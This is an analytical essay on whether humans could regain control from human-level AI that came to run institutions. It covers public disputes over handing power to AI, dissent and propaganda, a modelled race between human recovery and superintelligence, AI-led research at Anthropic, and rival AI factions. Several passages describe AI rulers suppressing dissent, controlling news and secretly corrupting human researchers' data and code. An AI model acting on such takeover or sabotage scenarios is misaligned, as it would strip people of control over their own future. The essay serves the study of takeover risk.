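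Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. According to Castro, Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build.

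On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither company convinced everyone. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements support the original interpretation of him as a handoverist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that most AI leaders know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He says every alternative he knows of is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligence.

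This dispute is mostly about AI that far surpasses people. People would have much less reason on principle to hand power to AIs of ordinary ability, because no one could argue that those AIs were wiser than everyone else. People could still choose them for being cheaper, more patient and harder to bribe. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable for any single task, but the AIs in the firms and ministries scenario took over one task at a time. To delegate without losing control, people would need to be able to take back all the tasks together, as well as each one separately.

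The leaders' public statements suggest that openly advocating a handover is unpopular, and polls show wide unease about the industry. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs. These answers are only indirect evidence of what people think about being ruled by AI, but they do show that people are willing to object to AI when they see how it might harm them.

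Today's opposition to AI rule is evidence against a quick, open handover with public consent. It is weaker evidence about what people who grow up under AI rule would accept, and many insiders who dislike the idea already seem resigned to it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's report on the lecture (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that AI rule wasn't his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. Resignation isn't approval, but it may be how an adaptive preference begins, as people stop wanting what they think they can't have.

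### What could end acceptance

AIs of roughly human ability would make mistakes, some of them disastrous, and a famine or a lost war could turn people against them. A crisis could also increase support for AI control, since frightened people often rally around whoever seems able to protect them. Duvenaud expects a comfortable and possibly long period, followed by a frightening one when the growing machine economy begins to compete with people for land or energy. By then, people might want control back but have few ways to get it.

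Elster's account gives some reason for hope. He thinks adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option returns, whereas people who have tried both options and chosen one are more likely to stick with it. If people accepted AI rule only because they saw no alternative, they might quickly want power again if a war between AI factions gave them a real chance of gaining it.

Dissenters can have a large effect when many people privately want change. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, so all 100 riot. If the person who needed one example needs two instead, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds' opinions are so similar that no poll could reliably tell them apart. A population under AI rule might therefore look contented until shortly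 before it revolted. But such a revolt could spread only if people still wanted change, and a regime that controlled the news could hide the first dissenters from everyone else.

Jacob Coxon's public dissent had a large effect when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. AI researchers had debated the risk of human extinction for years, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned of the debate, many through his resignation post. He could reach them because the AIs he was warning about didn't control what they read.

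Young people often reject their parents' views, and MacAskill worries that designing new generations would remove this source of moral progress. Suppose, for illustration, that in each generation 10% of the children of contented parents become dissenters, and 60% of dissenters' children remain dissenters. However few dissenters there are at first, they eventually make up 20% of the population. If better propaganda cuts the 10% to 1%, their share settles at about 2.4%, which is still nearly 200 million people in a population of 8 billion. If a regime could design the children of contented parents so that none dissented, dissenters would fall from 20% of the population to almost nobody in about 42 generations.

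A regime that relied on persuasion would have to persuade every generation. If each generation had a 2% chance of demanding control back, the chance that at least one would do so within 34 generations, or about 850 years, would be about 50%. The people demanding control would then face the AIs' weapons, their own dependence on the AIs, and their lack of practice after centuries without control.

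## Whether human-level AI in power would build superintelligence

Dependence, lost skills and contentment might keep people out of power for centuries, but AI might not stay at human level for that long. AIs that ran the world's laboratories and chip factories could use them to build a superintelligence. If they did so before people regained control, people might never regain it.

The claim that humans could permanently lose control to human-level AI might mean that people would never regain control even if AI stopped improving. This version is hard to show, because the chance of recovery would have to fall to near zero and stay there even though the AIs would make mistakes, fight one another and have no great advantage in intelligence.

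Or they might mean that people would lose control to human-level AI, which would later build a superintelligence that made the loss permanent. In that case, the obstacles to recovery would only have to delay people until the superintelligence was built. A country that needed thirty years to train new grid controllers could run out of time even if its plan would otherwise have worked.

Superintelligence still makes a two-stage loss permanent, much as in Bostrom's argument about a singleton. But people would already have lost power when the AIs built it, so they would have no say in whether to build it or what goals to give it.

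### A race between recovery and superintelligence

Suppose humans regain control at a constant rate of r a year, AIs build a superintelligence at a constant rate of s a year, and a superintelligence ends all chance of recovery. The chance that humans recover first is then r/(r + s). If r is 2%, that chance is about 9% when s is 20% and about 67% when s is 1%.

| Yearly rate of human recovery | Superintelligence at 1% a year | At 5% a year | At 20% a year |
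|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 67% | 29% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% | 33% |

With rates of 2% and 20%, half of these races end within about three years. Assuming constant rates favors people here, because it allows recovery even in the first year. If recovery always took at least thirty years, the chance that no superintelligence arrived in that time would be about 74% if its annual chance of arriving were 1%, but about 0.1% if it were 20%.

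Nobody knows how fast AIs in power would build a superintelligence. If their yearly chance of building one is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and humans have a 2% chance each year of regaining control, humans have about a 38% chance of regaining control first. If neither has happened after thirty years, the 1% rate is almost certainly the right one, and humans' chance of regaining control first rises to about 67%. So the longer AIs rule without building a superintelligence, the more likely humans are to regain control first, provided that their yearly chance of doing so hasn't fallen.

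The calculation also assumes that nobody could recover control from a superintelligence, and there are good reasons to expect recovery to become much harder. MacAskill assumes in his Forethought essay that human-level AI would set off explosive technological progress, so that within years or decades civilisation would develop many of the inventions that make a regime stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in their Forethought report that the world's values might even settle without much deliberate effort. This could happen if no major technologies were left to invent, people no longer died of old age, AIs were easy to align with any goal, and no goal gave an AI an advantage in gaining power. A superintelligence could bring about most of these conditions much sooner than human-level AIs could.

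However, a superintelligence might restore human control. A faction that cared about people could build one for that purpose. The AIs in power might also fail to give it their own goals, and it might happen to favour human government. Or it might discover moral truths that its makers had missed, if such truths exist, and conclude that people should govern themselves. In the example with rates of 2% and 20%, the share of losses that became permanent would fall from 91% to 82% if one superintelligence in ten restored human control.

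But a superintelligence that gave people control could probably take it back. Unless it also gave them a way to prevent that, they would be like Pettit's slave with a kind master.

### How much AI research AI already does

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and worked with people on more than 90% of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It did none of the work fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

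The 26% comes from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude models investigate and rate how far AI had automated each one. The same method gave under 1% for February. Claude may misjudge its own contribution, but a fixed bias in its ratings would not explain such a large rise in six months.

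AI could do a quarter of the work without speeding up progress, for instance by doing only the easy parts. The best outside evidence on whether progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4.

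*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

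A single doubling of the pace matters, but it would not produce superintelligence overnight. If superintelligence would take 20 years at the old pace, it would take ten at twice that pace. If the pace then doubled again every year, it would take less than three and a half. METR's estimate supports one doubling but doesn't show that others will follow.

AIs in power would have some advantages over today's companies in building superintelligence. They could give research more of the world's chips and electricity, and nobody could make them wait for human approval. If they belonged to rival factions, each faction might also hurry for fear that another would finish first.

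### What could slow the research down

Speeding up research in one area often just moves the bottleneck to another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. If AI did that 90% ten times faster, research would go only about 5.3 times faster.

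Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal view, infers from this increase that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with its best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR later estimated that models are improving about twice as fast, which suggests that much of the extra output doesn't turn into progress, though these figures measure different things.

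An AI regime could get rid of human code review, but it would still need chips for its experiments. It could divert existing chips to research, but only until it was using all of them. If research already used a tenth of the world's AI chips, diverting the rest would raise its supply tenfold but badly damage the economy that relied on them. To get more chips running after that, the regime would have to build factories, data centres and power stations, which human-level AIs could not do as quickly as they could write software.

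Research may also need judgment that AIs lack. Anthropic tested this on 129 cases in which its researchers had chosen a poor next step. Models received only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, shown how the session had ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other cases, where the human's choice had been good, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time. As with the research proposals in TASTE, AI is not yet reliably better than experts at deciding what to do next.

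Anthropic acknowledges that more computing power and data might never produce the judgment of a great researcher, and that progress could stall until someone finds a new basic design for AI models. It considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has levelled off. It also argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, which AI already handles well.

The pace of research in 2026 may be a poor guide to what AIs would achieve in the scenario where they run firms and ministries. At that pace, AI would probably have passed human level long before human-level AIs ran so many institutions. So something must have slowed it down, such as a shortage of chips, a missing idea or a treaty. A shortage or a missing idea would not disappear just because AIs were in charge.

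Today's pace of AI progress is better evidence about a loss of control in the next few years than about a later one. Superintelligence might quickly follow such an early loss, but the AIs would still depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so people would have a better chance of recovering control than they would decades later.

### Whether AI rulers would want a successor

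AIs in power might be able to build a superintelligence but decide not to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AIs that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. It might have different goals, and it would be better at getting its way.

An AI can't avoid this danger just by giving its successor the same instructions. In Salib's example, a company trains an AI to make paper clips by rewarding it for each one. Because the AI makes them out of wire, it comes to care about bending metal. It then uses the same rewards to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster and comes to care about casting. The company gets more paper clips, but the metal that the first AI wanted to bend is cast instead. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among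 the billions of numbers that make up its network, which nobody knows how to do.

AIs do pick up unintended goals in this way. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests in an environment with more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

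Salib argues that what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing this danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the same goals as its own. He expects AIs to gain them in that order, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the best AI models, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, if the AIs can influence it. A forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, similarly concludes that a misaligned AI will rapidly improve itself only if it can solve alignment.

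If Salib is right, progress toward superintelligence might slow considerably after AIs took power, since people would no longer be pushing the research forward. But the AIs might solve alignment themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, which is close to what an AI ruler would need to know before it built a superintelligence. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the problem remains open, but AIs seem able to work on it.

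AI rulers could also reach superintelligence in steps that each seemed safe. If each new model were only slightly more capable than the last and had a 2% chance of having unacceptable goals, the rulers might accept that risk for better weapons or a richer economy. After 34 such steps, the chance that at least one model had unacceptable goals would be about 50%.

The AIs could also keep their goals unchanged and run on faster hardware. Salib considers this relatively safe for the AIs, though he warns that a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities. He thinks people would have a good chance of noticing an AI trying to build its own chip factory, but AIs that already governed would not need to hide it.

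Some AIs might not care what a successor did. An AI that wanted only to finish its current task, or to obey an order to build the best possible model, would have no reason to avoid building a successor. Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on its own successors, but people assign that work, so it shows little about what AIs would choose without orders.

### Whether rival AIs could agree to hold back

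Even if most AIs in power were reluctant to build superintelligence, others might still build it. If each of 100 AI factions able to build it had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be almost 10%.

Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people, because they might show one another their code and exact copies could predict each other's decisions. He also expects only a few AIs to be able to improve themselves at first. That might be true if AIs took power suddenly, but not in the scenario of the firms and ministries, where AIs with many different aims would already be running thousands of organisations.

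The factions' fear of superintelligence could still help them agree not to build it. Salib suggests that everyone may prefer a world without it, since whoever built it might lose control of it. Each faction would then hold back if it was confident that the others would too, as in the version of the two-country example where cheating gained little.

It would be hard to be confident that everyone had paused. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that whoever continued in secret while others paused could gain the lead. AI factions would face the same difficulty, although they might be better than people at inspecting one another's computers.

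### Whether a regime that could stop the research would be permanent anyway

AI rulers who feared a superintelligence would also have to stop people from building one. Salib suggests that AIs might secretly corrupt human researchers' data, put errors in their code or damage their equipment. AIs in power could ban the research openly. Such a ban would make superintelligence less likely and also stop people from building powerful AIs of their own to help them regain control.

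A halt would improve people's chances only if it slowed research more than it slowed their recovery. Suppose the regime's surveillance cut the yearly chance of superintelligence from 20% to 1% and that of human recovery from 2% to 0.1%. Humans would still recover first only about 9% of the time, but it would typically take about 63 years, instead of three, for either to happen. If the surveillance left their chance of recovery at 2%, they would recover first about 67% of the time.

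If an AI regime governed the whole world, the chance that someone would build superintelligence and the chance that humans would retake power would probably fall together. To enforce a ban on superintelligence for thousands of years, the regime would have to find every secret project, keep its own officials from starting one, and stay strong enough to punish anyone who did. A regime that could do this could probably also find most armed rebels, since an army is harder to hide than a computer program. It might be secure enough to keep people out of power permanently without building superintelligence, though it would still have to keep its own goals from gradually changing to favor human government.

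But a halt doesn't always require that much power. If superintelligence needed chips that only three factories could make, a regime could prevent it by guarding those factories, even if it had little control over the countryside. If research had stopped because nobody knew how to continue, the regime might not be enforcing the halt at all. People could still take back control from a regime this weak by going on strike or winning over some of its AIs.

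Rival factions could also maintain a halt by inspecting one another, even if no single regime were strong enough to rule them all. They might watch each other's data centres closely but pay little attention to people. Such an agreement would be most likely to break down in a war, when the factions might also need human help. That might be people's best chance to bargain for power or seize it, but they would have to act before a faction finished building a superintelligence.
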